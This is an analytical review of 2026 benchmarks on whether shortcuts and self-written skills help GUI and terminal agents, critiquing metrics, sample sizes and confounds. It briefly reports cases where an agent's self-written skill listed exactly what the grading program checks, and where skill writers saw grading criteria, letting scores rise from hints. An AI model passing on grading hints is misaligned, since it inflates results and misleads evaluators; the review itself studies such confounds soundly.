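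The results still depend on T3A, although Zhao and colleagues call the design unbiased. The ready-made library added 10 percentage points for T3A, 28 for MobileAgentV2 and nothing for ScaleCUA-32B, so the generated libraries might well rank differently if another agent used them. Results for dynamic shortcuts are especially likely to vary, since the agent using them has to find each target.

This test mainly measures two of the four abilities that a complete test would cover: writing a routine and doing better because of it. The model doesn't need to notice that a sub-task recurs, because the researchers prompt it to write shortcuts after every task. Finding the right shortcut is also easier than it would be in practice, because the harness searches the instruction for app names and offers only the shortcuts for those apps.

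### How the generated libraries compared

Shortcut success is the share of shortcut calls that ran successfully. Time is the average number of seconds per task. The step ratio compares the agent with the human baseline:

step ratio = average of (agent's steps / human's steps), over the tasks the agent completed

A shortcut call counts as one step, however many taps it performs. If a person needs five taps to put a charger in the cart and an agent does it with one call to add_product, the ratio of the agent's steps to the person's is 0.2.

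| Library given to T3A | Task success | Shortcut success | Step ratio | Calls per task | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | – | 0.96 | – | 188.93 |
| Ready-made | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.45 | 152.15 |
| Whole-task replay | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 3.04 | 244.61 |
| Sub-task replay | 0.43 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 236.67 |
| Dynamic | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 216.24 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 0.49 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 224.87 |

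Only one in ten calls to a whole-task replay worked. These replays identify each target by a fixed position on the screen or in the list of screen elements, so a pop-up can make them fail, as in the shopping example. Longer replays are also more likely to fail because they have more actions that can go wrong. If each action worked 83% of the time, a replay of twelve actions, about the average human path in the benchmark, would finish about 10% of the time, and a three-action replay would finish 57% of the time. Sub-task replays worked 73% of the time, above even the three-action estimate, although they also use fixed positions, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

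Another likely reason is that a whole-task replay assumes a particular starting point. T3A called such replays about three times per task, and a failed call may leave the phone on a screen halfway through the task, where restarting from the first recorded action makes even less sense. A whole-task replay also includes details that few other tasks share. The Chrome example lets the user change the query, but it always opens the third result and clears the history.

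All four generated libraries made T3A slower than having no shortcuts, by between 14% for the dynamic ones and 29% for whole-task replay. Longer failed attempts could explain some of the slowdown but not all of it, since the Mobile-Agent-E library raised the success rate and still added 19% to the time. When a shortcut call fails, T3A has to work out where it has ended up and then do the steps itself. Even a successful replay has to wait for each screen to load. The ready-made library cut the time by 19% according to Zhao and colleagues' table, but by about 16% according to their text.

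Of the 88 ready-made shortcuts, 81 are API calls or deep links, which can skip screens. The generated shortcuts consist of taps and typing from earlier runs, so they still have to go through those screens. Part of the gap between ready-made and generated shortcuts therefore comes from the kind of shortcut, regardless of who wrote it. It would be fairer to compare the generated shortcuts with tap sequences written by people for the same sub-tasks. Zhao and colleagues call the ready-made library a reference upper bound, but it deliberately leaves out the repeated sub-tasks, so in principle a good generated library could beat it.

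### Two metrics that can mislead

Zhao and colleagues describe dynamic shortcuts as the most efficient of the generated kinds because their step ratio was 0.82, but that ratio leaves out failed tasks, so failing a hard task can improve it. Suppose an agent completes an easy task in 5 steps, the same as a person, and a hard one in 30 where a person needs 20. Its ratios are 1.0 and 1.5, which average 1.25. If a bad shortcut makes it fail the hard task, the average falls to 1.0. T3A completed fewer tasks with dynamic shortcuts than with none, and fewer still with whole-task replay, yet both libraries improved its step ratio. The table doesn't show how much of this improvement came from failing hard tasks. Comparing steps only on tasks that T3A completed both with and without each library would show this.

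The ratio also doesn't account for how long each step takes. With dynamic shortcuts, T3A used fewer steps on the tasks it completed but took 27 seconds longer per task on average. Someone waiting for an order would care more about the time. The results for generated libraries don't include token use, so they don't show whether the agent became cheaper to run. They also leave out the cost of making each library, which a break-even calculation would need.

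The number of shortcut calls is a worse guide. Whole-task replay had the most calls but the lowest success rate, even though the benchmark treats more calls as better. Multiplying the number of calls by their success rate gives about 0.3 successful calls per task for whole-task replay, 0.7 for dynamic shortcuts and for Mobile-Agent-E, 0.9 for sub-task replay and 1.45 for the ready-made library. Even successful calls may not help. With sub-task replay, which had the most successful calls of any generated library, T3A completed no more tasks than without shortcuts and took 25% longer.

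### How much 69 tasks can show

The differences in success are small for a test of this size. For a success rate p measured on n tasks, the usual 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a success rate of 43% with n = 69, the 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 55%, which includes the success rates of all six conditions.

Because T3A attempts the same tasks each time, comparing the results task by task could be more precise. The rates imply that it completed 30 tasks without shortcuts and 34 with the Mobile-Agent-E library. Even if those shortcuts fixed four failures and caused no new ones, a result that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight, so the gain is too small to rely on. With the ready-made library, T3A completed 36 tasks. If that library fixed six failures and caused none, the chance would be one in 32, but if it fixed ten and caused four, the chance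 would be nearly one in five. The averages don't show which happened. The evidence for the ready-made shortcuts is stronger because several other agents also improved with them when tested on the full set of 139 tasks.

Zhao and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor a measure of variation for the generated libraries. Language-model agents can take different actions on the same task, so a single run of each condition may be unusually good or bad by chance. All four libraries were slower than the same single run without shortcuts, and if that run happened to be unusually fast, all four would look slow. The low reliability of whole-task replay is better supported, because it comes from about 210 calls (three per task) and the gap to the other libraries is very large.

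The shortcuts appear to have been tested on the same tasks used to write them. Zhao and colleagues say both stages used the same random half of the benchmark, and they mention no held-out tasks. If so, T3A could sometimes use a shortcut that came from the task it was attempting, and the scores may overstate how well the shortcuts would work on new tasks. Whole-task replay would also be less effective than its result suggests, since a replay should do best on the task it came from. The harness restores the phone's saved state each time, but it doesn't control Amazon's search results, which may change between runs.

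### When no shortcut fits

An agent with a library must also recognise when not to use it. In one failed run, the agent had to search for attractions near Berlin in a travel app but called search_hotel() instead. In another, it had to open and like the first short video in a list of search results, but it kept calling a shortcut to the app's general page of short videos and never tapped the first result.

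To measure this problem, Zhao and colleagues chose 23 cross-app tasks on which agents had done reasonably well without shortcuts. For each task, they removed every relevant ready-made shortcut and left irrelevant ones in the list, so an agent would do best to ignore the list.

| Model | Successes without shortcuts | Successes with irrelevant shortcuts | Relative fall | Irrelevant calls per task | Extra steps per task |
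|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 13 | 12 | 7.7% | 0.48 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 12 | 11 | 8.3% | 1.91 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 10 | 9 | 10.0% | 1.09 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 | 6 | 25.0% | 1.26 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 9 | 3 | 66.7% | 2.48 | 9.7 |

The smallest Qwen model lost two-thirds of its successes. The largest made nearly two irrelevant calls per task but completed only one fewer task, which suggests that recovering from a bad call matters as well as avoiding it. Relative drops of 7.7%, 8.3% and 10.0% each represent a single lost task, so the percentages make some small differences look larger than they are.

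A second run without any shortcuts would have made the test more convincing. When researchers choose tasks partly because agents succeeded on them, some of those successes will have been lucky, and scores tend to fall on the next attempt even if nothing else changes. Scores on this benchmark also seem to vary a lot between runs. Without shortcuts, Qwen3-VL-4B completed five of the 47 cross-app tasks (10.6%) in the main results, but nine in the distractor test, which used only 23 cross-app tasks. The two counts can't come from the same run. If the second count comes from a new run under the same conditions, chance alone changed the model's score by at least four tasks. The fall from nine to three is still the clearest result in the test, but it may overstate the harm.

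With relevant shortcuts available, Qwen3-VL-4B gained less than one point in success on the full benchmark and used 16.3% more steps. Zhao and colleagues link this to unnecessary calls, which made up 33.5% of its total, compared with 4.8% for GLM-4.5V. But Qwen3-VL-32B had an even higher share, 44.8%, and still used 10.8% fewer steps than without shortcuts. An agent that finds most of the useful shortcuts, as that model did, evidently still benefits despite making unnecessary calls.

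### Checking the automated judge

MAS-Bench uses language models to judge whether each run succeeded. Gemini-2.5-Flash first describes every action and how the screen changed. Gemini-2.5-Pro then gives a verdict based on the task, these descriptions and the last three screenshots. Zhao and colleagues compared the verdicts with human ones on 278 runs.

| Runs checked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
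| 184 single-app | 98.1% | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| 94 cross-app | 92.5% | 98.0% | 95.1% |

Precision is the share of runs the judge passed that people also passed, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge passed. The paper's main text gives only the single-app precision and F1. On the cross-app tasks, about one in thirteen of the judge's passes was wrong.

This judge did much better than the one in ReUseIt. However, all 278 runs came from MobileAgentV2 with the ready-made shortcuts. The judge could make different mistakes when T3A used a broken replay, for example if the replay left a screen that looked finished when the task wasn't. With about 30 passes per condition, one or two wrong verdicts would be unsurprising, and the best generated library gained only four tasks.

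### Later tests on phones

Replay works much better if the agent checks each step. Bai, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Reuse, Rewrite, or Reject*, save each action of a successful run with what the screen showed before and after it. On a similar task, the harness compares the next saved action with the current instruction and screen, then reuses the action, rewrites a value such as the quantity, or rejects the action and lets the model decide. After each reused action, it checks that the expected change happened. When ordering two milk teas, for example, it would reuse the steps that lead to the drink, change the saved quantity from one to two, and check that the screen shows two.

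On real phones, the full system succeeded 92–98% of the time when the phone's state, a value in the request or the wording had changed, 35–50 percentage points more than replay alone. This supports the view that whole-task replay failed in MAS-Bench mainly because nothing checked whether the saved actions still fitted the screen.

Bai and colleagues also tested five agents on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 apps. More than 80% of the actions were replayed without calling the model, and the agents finished 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast. Success rates fell slightly for all five, for instance from 59.1% to 57.7% for GUI-Owl-7B and from 71.7% to 67.8% for GELab-Zero-4B. They couldn't have risen, because each was calculated by multiplying the agent's original success rate by the share of its recorded successes that replay could reproduce. The test can therefore show that a routine makes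 an agent faster, but not that it helps the agent do something it couldn't do before.

Bai and colleagues' speed comparison avoids one weakness of the MAS-Bench step ratio because it covers only tasks that the agent completed both with and without replay. It leaves out the time spent recording runs and building the templates. Each agent also reuses its own successful runs, so the test doesn't show whether the routines would help another agent. The times help explain why fewer model calls don't always save much time on a phone. On AndroidWorld, preparing for each action and reading the screen afterwards could account for 40% of the total time. If that part stayed the same, removing all the rest would make an agent at most 2.5 times as fast.

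*From Tapping to Hopping* (2026) reports further gains from deep links. Its agent, GUI-Hopper, was trained to use both taps and verified deep links. At all three model sizes tested, it succeeded more often than a similar agent trained only on taps and used 15–21% fewer steps. Steps were counted over every run, including failures, so the saving can't come from leaving out hard tasks, as it could with the MAS-Bench step ratio. GUI-Hopper also did better when it had to work without the links, so some of the improvement came from the training.

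### Later tests on browsers and desktops

The later test closest to the fixed-user design uses websites. In *WebXSkill*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) put skills from their own system and two existing ones into the same harness. The existing systems were SkillWeaver, which explores websites, and WALT, which turns a site's existing functions into tools. They tested all three on 154 tasks from WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, with two models as users.

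| Skills in the common harness | GPT-5 | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 45.5% |
| From SkillWeaver | 59.7% | 43.5% |
| From WALT | 62.3% | 44.2% |
| WebXSkill, run as one action | 69.5% | 48.7% |
| WebXSkill, followed step by step | 68.8% | 53.9% |

The older libraries made little difference, while the new one raised GPT-5's score by about ten points and Qwen's by up to eight. With GPT-5, both older libraries did worse in their original harnesses than in the common one, so a comparison of the complete systems would partly have measured the harnesses. But Wang and colleagues designed the common harness around their own skills, which may have given those skills an advantage.

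The results also show why testing skills with only one agent may not be enough. GPT-5 did about equally well whether it ran a skill as a single action or followed its steps, but Qwen did five points better following the steps. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen was less reliable at recovering when an automatic run went wrong. Their test also separates practice from evaluation more than MAS-Bench does. The skills come from separate, synthetic tasks on the same websites, and they excluded runs derived from the benchmarks.

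*Beyond Domains* (2026) presents SkillMigrator, a web agent that searches for skills by page layout so it can use a skill from one site on another. It needed 8–10% fewer model actions than earlier methods and succeeded about as often. This comparison again counts only successful runs, but the similar success rates make it less likely that SkillMigrator's average was lower just because it failed the hard tasks.

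Some desktop studies test the routines without measuring how much they help an agent. *CUA-Skill* (2026) reports that its skills for desktop programs worked an average of 76.4% of the time when run on their own, close to the 71–75% for the better generated shortcuts in MAS-Bench. At that rate, a task that needed three skills in a row would succeed less than half the time, unless the agent could recover from failures. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) groups similar pieces of past runs and turns the groups into skill files. Five of its eight groups closely matched known skills. In the main test, a model predicts which skills come next in a sequence, which it could do well even if the files didn't help an agent with the task.

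In *Work2Skill* (2026), the agent that carries out the task gets the finished skill and its attached files but not the recording they came from. If a formula or a stopping condition is missing from these, the agent can't recover it from the recording, so the omission can show up in the results.

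## Skills written before a task and skills learned from doing it

Researchers use the term "self-generated skills" both for skills a model writes from what it already believes about a task and for skills an agent writes after working out what a run has taught it. These require different abilities. A model that writes a guide to buying a charger before opening the shopping app can't know about this shop's advertisements and pop-ups. The agent learns about them from runs like A and B, so only a skill based on such runs counts as discovery from experience.

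A skill written beforehand may still help by making the model plan more carefully or by passing a stronger model's knowledge to a weaker one. But a model that writes a skill for itself gains no new facts, and any mistaken belief it holds becomes an instruction. In Trace2Skill, for instance, a spreadsheet skill that a model drafted without practice helped only after the model revised it using trajectories.

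### How much good skills help

*SkillsBench* measures how much skills help agents that work in a terminal. It has two versions, one from February (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and one from June (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The June version has 87 tasks in eight domains, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. A person wrote each task's instruction, and a fixed program checks the result. The curated skills come from public collections or from the contributors' professional experience. They have to apply to a whole class of tasks, and the researchers rejected skills that contained a task's file names, commands or expected outputs. The instruction never mentions the skills, so the agent has to find and open the right one itself.

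Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times with the curated skills and three times without. Average success was 33.9% without the skills and 50.5% with them, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. In one task, the agent has to find which river stations are at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With the curated skill, which specifies the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and the function calls to fit it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time.

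The average gain was measured under favourable conditions. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they chose skills from the best quarter of those available. On a 12-point quality scale, the benchmark's skills average 10.1 and public skills 6.2. Even so, agents did worse with the curated skills than without them on 13 of the 87 tasks. Scores rose by 10.1 points on tasks with four or more skills, compared with 18 to 19 points on tasks with one to three, but these are different tasks, so the number of skills may not be the reason.

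### Writing the skill before the attempt

Both versions of SkillsBench also test agents that write their own skills. The February version prompts the agent to write down relevant procedures before solving the task. The June version uses two sessions. In the first, an agent receives the task, its files and a single skill, Anthropic's guide to writing skills, and is told to write skills for this type of task without solving the task itself. In the second, a fresh agent attempts the task with only the generated skills available.

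| Version | Model | No skills | Self-generated | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0% | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6% | 32.0% | 44.5% |
| February | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| February | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 27.7% |
| February | GPT-5.2 | 30.6% | 25.0% | 44.7% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
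| June | GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| June | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

In February, the five models scored an average of 1.3 points lower with self-generated skills than without skills. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.2, as the other four averaged only 0.3 points lower. Li and colleagues found two common faults in the trajectories. Some models wrote advice that was too vague to help, such as recommending pandas, a Python data library, without naming the functions to call. In specialised fields such as manufacturing and finance, models often didn't recognise that they needed special knowledge.

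The June results are much worse. Self-generated skills lowered success by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while curated skills raised it by 18.2, 19.7 and 24.8. The tasks and the procedure changed along with the models, so the drop isn't evidence that newer models write worse skills. In February, the agent that wrote the advice then did the task. In June, a second agent did the task, starting without any of the first one's reasoning, and had to discover the skill files for itself. The June writer could also inspect the task's files, so its skills could draw on slightly more than what the model already believed.

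Two irregularities in the June runs don't explain the falls in score. A few trials are missing: 3 of 261 each for Claude and GPT-5.5, and 8 of 261 for Gemini. Even if all of them had succeeded, they would add only about 1 point to Claude's and GPT-5.5's scores and 3 to Gemini's. Claude also ran at a higher effort setting with self-generated skills than without skills, which should have raised its score.

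### What went wrong in the June runs

Li and colleagues audited about a dozen trajectories from the second session. They chose these because success differed sharply between conditions, and they give three causes for the low scores.

The second agent often never opened the generated skills. Of 12 audited trajectories from Codex and Gemini CLI (the harnesses for GPT-5.5 and Gemini), 10 contain no sign that the agent listed, read or mentioned them.

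In Claude Code, the harness for Claude, the session for writing the skill and the session for solving the task shared one trial, so writing the skill could use up the attempt. In one task, which was to convert a 3D scene to another file format, the agent writing the skill made a correct conversion and checked it. It saved the result only in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The trial's log ends while the agent is still writing the skill.

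When the second agent did use a generated skill, it could repeat the skill's mistakes. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the skill stated that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres and included a script with a thousandfold conversion. In both attempts, the agent ran the script without questioning it, and the mass was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill warns against this assumption. However, ten days after these runs, the researchers changed the checking program so that it also accepts the answer in millimetres, so the example is weaker evidence against the generated skill. In another task, on measuring vital signs by radar, the generated script had limits too loose to catch its own implausible result and left out a cross-check that the curated skill includes.

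These causes don't fully account for the results. Scores fell most with Codex and Gemini CLI, but writing used up the attempt only in Claude Code. For Codex and Gemini CLI, the researchers had generated the skills in advance, and the audited agents mostly ignored them. A skill that an agent never opens can't lower its score. Perhaps wrong advice did more damage in the trajectories that the audit left out, or these runs differed from the baseline in some other way. A dozen extreme cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Li and colleagues caution that the deficit combines the effects of the skills' quality, the difficulty of finding them, and interference between the two sessions.

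The audit also undermines the clearest success. On a task about a web page whose contents jump around as it loads, Claude succeeded every time with its own skill and never with the curated one. The agent that wrote the skill had worked in the same environment that the checking program would later inspect. Its skill named the faulty components and listed every page element that the program checks. The rules for curated skills forbid including the answers to a specific task in this way.

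### The cold-start objection

Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026) object in *SkillEvolBench* that SkillsBench tests a cold start, because the agent writes its skills before it has attempted the task or received any feedback. Their paper came out in May, before the June version of SkillsBench, but the objection applies to both versions. The objection is sound, because Li and colleagues concluded in February that models can't reliably write the procedures they benefit from reading, but tested only procedures written without practice.

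To test learning from experience, Lei and colleagues built 180 tasks in 30 families of six. In one family, for example, online services return results a page at a time, and the agent has to learn a procedure for collecting every page. The agent learns from three tasks in each family: a basic case, a case that needs an additional step and a case that looks different but needs the same procedure. After an attempt, a separate model call receives a summary of the trajectory and feedback from the checking program, and can then write a new skill, revise an existing one or leave the skill library unchanged.

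The researchers then freeze the library, so the agent can read its skills but not change them, and give the agent the family's three remaining tasks. One hides the need for the skill inside a broader request. Another includes a tempting shortcut that passes superficial checks. The last requires the agent to combine the skill with others.

The table gives average success on these held-out tasks for ten models.

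| What the agent has | Success on held-out tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 34.7% | – |
| Skill written beforehand and never revised | 32.1% | −2.56 |
| Skill written after the first learning task, revised after later failures | 32.1% | −2.56 |
| Skill written after the first learning task, revised after every later one | 35.1% | +0.44 |
| Summaries of earlier runs instead of skills | 37.6% | +2.9 |

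The ten models made 900 attempts in each condition, so a fall of 2.56 points is 23 fewer successes and a gain of 0.44 points is four more. When the agent revised its skill only after failures, the skill was no better on new tasks than one written with no experience. Revising it after successes too gave better results, but only slightly better than having no skill.

The skills did help on the tasks they came from. Lei and colleagues reran the learning tasks with the finished library. With skills revised after failures, average success was 4 points higher than without skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 40.0% to 53.3% on these repeats but fell from 35.6% to 32.2% on the held-out tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 10.0 points on the repeats but lost 5.6 on the held-out tasks, so testing only the repeats would have missed both models' losses.

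Agents did best when they could read summaries of earlier runs. Lei and colleagues take this as evidence that turning a run into a skill discards details that later tasks need. But part of the advantage may come from retrieval, because the harness supplied summaries from the right family, whereas an agent with skills worked from a library that covered five families.

The experiment doesn't show that people would have written better skills. Lei and colleagues also tested skills that a model drafted and people refined, and without further revision these lowered success by 2.44 points, almost as much as the skills written beforehand. The researchers left gaps in the refined skills for the agent to fill from experience, and they designed the held-out tasks to expose incomplete procedures. The curated skills in SkillsBench had no such gaps and came with tasks selected to suit them, which probably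 explains much of the difference between the two benchmarks' results.

### Both kinds of skill in one benchmark

Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoClawBench*, also compare skills written beforehand with skills learned from a run. Their benchmark has 100 tasks with 502 sub-problems. Most tasks contain five similar cases, such as five log files to analyse or five invoices to process, so the agent has a reason to write down a general procedure. There are three conditions:

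- The agent solves the task directly and may not create skills.
- The agent writes skills for the task without producing the final outputs, then solves the task in a fresh workspace with those skills.
- The agent solves the task without skills and writes skills based on that run, then solves the same task again in a fresh workspace.

A program compares the skill files before and after each run that uses them, to make sure the agent hasn't rewritten them. Peng and colleagues tested five models in two harnesses, OpenClaw and nanobot. The scores are averages over 101 tasks, including a simple one that checks whether the software works.

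| Model | Harness | No skills | Written beforehand (skills created) | Written after a first run (skills created) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | nanobot | 90.97% | 92.90% (99) | 94.50% (99) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | OpenClaw | 18.88% | 17.00% (26) | 19.10% (20) |
| GPT-5.4 | nanobot | 96.13% | 96.73% (101) | 96.17% (100) |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 18.63% | 18.07% (22) | 1.14% (0) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | nanobot | 88.71% | 87.41% (100) | 89.77% (82) |
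| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw | 19.11% | 19.42% (22) | 19.36% (20) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | nanobot | 56.45% | 59.90% (70) | 54.33% (39) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | OpenClaw | 19.16% | 17.38% (21) | 19.12% (22) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | nanobot | 77.77% | 4.80% (27) | 0.99% (0) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw | 19.99% | 15.06% (21) | 0.00% (0) |

The best result for learning from a run was MiniMax-M2.7's rise from 90.97% to 94.50% in nanobot, and the worst was DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fall from 77.77% to 0.99% in the same harness. Peng and colleagues conclude that learning skills from runs helps only in some cases and can be inefficient, since writing and then using skills took more tokens in total than solving the tasks directly.

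### Collapses with no skill to blame

The three scores near zero in the "after a first run" column all belong to models that created no skills. A score of 0.99% equals full marks on one task in 101. These models had no skills to follow in the second run, so poor or unsuitable skills, which Peng and colleagues blame for most of the falls, can't explain their low scores. They attempted the same tasks with a slightly different prompt and should have scored about as well as in the first condition.

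A small check on four tasks supports this. Peng and colleagues had the agent write a skill after its first run, then discarded the skill before the second. The agent scored 50.01%, compared with 54.24% when it solved the tasks directly. Having no skill therefore doesn't reduce an agent's score to zero. A technical failure, such as a lost connection to the model or a crash while the agent was writing the skill, would explain the collapses much better.

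The same reasoning applies to the 4.80% that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored in nanobot with skills written beforehand. The model created 27 skills, so at least 74 of the 101 tasks had none. Even if every skill had turned a perfect score into a zero, and the other tasks had gone as they did without skills, the overall score would still be about 51%, so bad advice can explain only a small part of the fall to 4.80%.

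OpenClaw's other scores may also reflect a problem unrelated to skills. With GPT-5.4 mini, it scored 80.96% in a separate run on 12 of the benchmark's tasks but only 19.11% on the full set. If those 12 tasks went about as well in the full run, the other tasks averaged about 11%. Of the 100 tasks, 21 are early ones with their own formats and 79 are later ones built to a common pattern. Wherever OpenClaw's models created any skills, they created 20 to 26, close to the number of early tasks. It looks as though OpenClaw failed nearly all the later tasks in every condition and wrote few or no skills for them. If so, its scores are weak evidence about whether skills help.

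### Repeating a task after seeing how it is graded

In the remaining results, the second run has two advantages it wouldn't have on a new task: the agent repeats the same task with the same files, and it follows a skill informed by the first attempt. The model that writes the skill receives the task prompt, a description of the expected behaviour, the grading criteria, the grade from the first run, and summaries of the output files and the transcript. It is told to help a later agent with "the same task". A skill could therefore raise the score by passing on hints about the grading, like those in the SkillsBench task about the unstable web page.

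Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't test transfer to related tasks. In SkillEvolBench, skills that helped on repeats often did harm on new tasks, so the gain for MiniMax-M2.7 isn't evidence that its skills would help on other tasks. The gains were also small, even though the task was identical and the writer knew the grading criteria. Leaving out the three collapses, writing skills after a first run changed scores by between −2.12 and +3.53 points.

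The benchmark could support a proper test of whether skills transfer between tasks. All 79 later tasks, including reconciling a company's accounts and sorting medical referrals, share one set of rules. Each case contains several packets of evidence, some of them outdated, unapproved or planted as decoys. The agent has to find the approved packet, verify a code calculated from its details and use only its final records. Researchers could let an agent write a skill after the accounting task and then give the agent the referral task.

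### One run for each condition

Each model did each task once per condition, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. The four-task check suggests that chance differences can be large. An empty skill, with no advice in it, raised the score by 19.84 points, from 54.24% to 74.08%. Skills written beforehand added 4.05 points, and an irrelevant skill added 1.52.

Differences between the prompts might explain some of this. Agents solving a task directly are instructed to work on each sub-problem independently from scratch, while agents using skills are instructed to validate their outputs before finishing. The instruction to validate could raise a score even if the skills are no good, and it affects the main comparison too. But the agent with the irrelevant skill should also have benefited from it, and that agent hardly improved. Neither the agent with the empty skill nor the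 agent whose skill Peng and colleagues threw away had any advice to follow, yet the second scored 24 points lower.

If the 19.84 points were pure chance, equally lucky results over 101 tasks would raise the average by roughly

19.84 × √(4/101) ≈ 3.9 points

This is only a rough guide, because scores near 91% have less room to vary than scores near 54%. Still, it is slightly more than the 3.53 points that MiniMax-M2.7 gained after a first run. The model had already gained 1.93 points with skills written beforehand, so its own experience appears to have added at most 1.6 points, or fewer than two tasks in 101.

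## Writing useful skills and using them are separate abilities

When one model both writes a skill and follows it, as in EvoClawBench, a low score could mean that the model wrote a poor skill or that it followed a good one badly. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two abilities by having models write skills for one another. Its project name, SkillLens, is also the title of two unrelated 2026 papers, one on reusing skills at several levels of detail and the other on an interactive tool for repairing them.

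### Five extractors and six targets

In each trial, the target, which is the model the researchers want to improve, attempts a set of training tasks over several rounds. An extractor then reads each trajectory and its outcome and notes up to three patterns. It merges these notes in groups of ten, much as Trace2Skill merges patches, and writes a single skill of at most 3,000 characters. The harness puts this skill in the target's prompt, and the target then attempts held-out tasks from the same domain.

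Six models serve as targets, and all but the smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, also serve as extractors. The five domains are household tasks (ALFWorld), spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench), software repair (SWE-bench Verified), web search (SEAL-0) and function calling (BFCL-v4). That makes 150 pairings of extractor and target. For each one, the gain in percentage points is

Δ = target's score with the skill − target's score without it

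Huang and colleagues average these gains in two ways. Extraction efficacy is an extractor's average Δ over the six targets, and target evolvability is a target's average Δ over the five extractors. The table shows every spreadsheet gain, rounded to one decimal place, with one column per extractor.

| Target | No skill | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Qwen3.5-35B | Target evolvability |
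|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.2% | +4.3 | +9.0 | +14.0 | +14.7 | +6.3 | +9.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.3% | +0.3 | +2.5 | +3.7 | +4.5 | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | −0.5 | −2.7 | +6.5 | +5.3 | +5.8 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | +2.7 | +1.8 | +1.5 | +6.2 | +7.3 | +3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 23.8% | +2.0 | +5.5 | +0.2 | +3.3 | −3.5 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.7% | +1.2 | +3.2 | −1.2 | +1.2 | +3.0 | +1.5 |
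| Extraction efficacy | | +1.7 | +3.2 | +4.1 | +5.9 | +3.3 | |

GPT-5.4's column gives its extraction efficacy:

(4.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 + 2.7 + 2.0 + 1.2) / 6 ≈ 1.7

Its row gives its target evolvability:

(4.3 + 9.0 + 14.0 + 14.7 + 6.3) / 5 ≈ 9.7

GPT-5.4 was the best of the six models at editing spreadsheets without a skill, and it gained the most from having one. Yet it wrote the least useful skills of the five extractors. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model that scored 12 points lower than GPT-5.4 on the tasks themselves, wrote the most useful ones.

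### How often the skills helped

Skills improved the target's score in 75% of the 150 pairings and lowered it in 25%. The averages below come from Huang and colleagues' published gains.

| Domain | Pairings that got worse, of 30 | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 14 (47%) | +0.5 |
| Web search | 10 (33%) | +2.3 |
| Function calling | 5 (17%) | +2.9 |
| Spreadsheets | 4 (13%) | +3.6 |
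| Software repair | 4 (13%) | +2.1 |

Chance could account for much of the apparent harm on household tasks. Scores there move in steps of about 0.25 points, which fits 134 tasks run three times, or 402 attempts. If each attempt were an independent draw with a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two scores, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, would be

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 402) ≈ 3.5 points

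The largest loss in that domain is 3.48 points. Testing the same tasks each time makes the comparison more precise than this formula implies, but a skill with no effect would still lower the score about half the time. The 14 losses also aren't independent, because they all belong to four of the six targets and each target has only one baseline. An unusually high baseline score could make a whole row look harmful.

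### Do stronger models write better skills?

GPT-5.4 ranked last on spreadsheets but was the second-best extractor on web search. Averaged over all five domains, the smaller model in both the GPT and Gemini families wrote the more useful skills. Skills from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-mini each added about 3.1 points, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.4, 1.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.3 for Qwen3.5-35B.

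On average, models did no better with skills they had written themselves than with skills written by other models. In the table's 25 pairings where the extractor and the target are the same model, the skills added an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.6 for skills that other models wrote for the same five targets. In five of the 25 pairings, the model's own skill made it worse.

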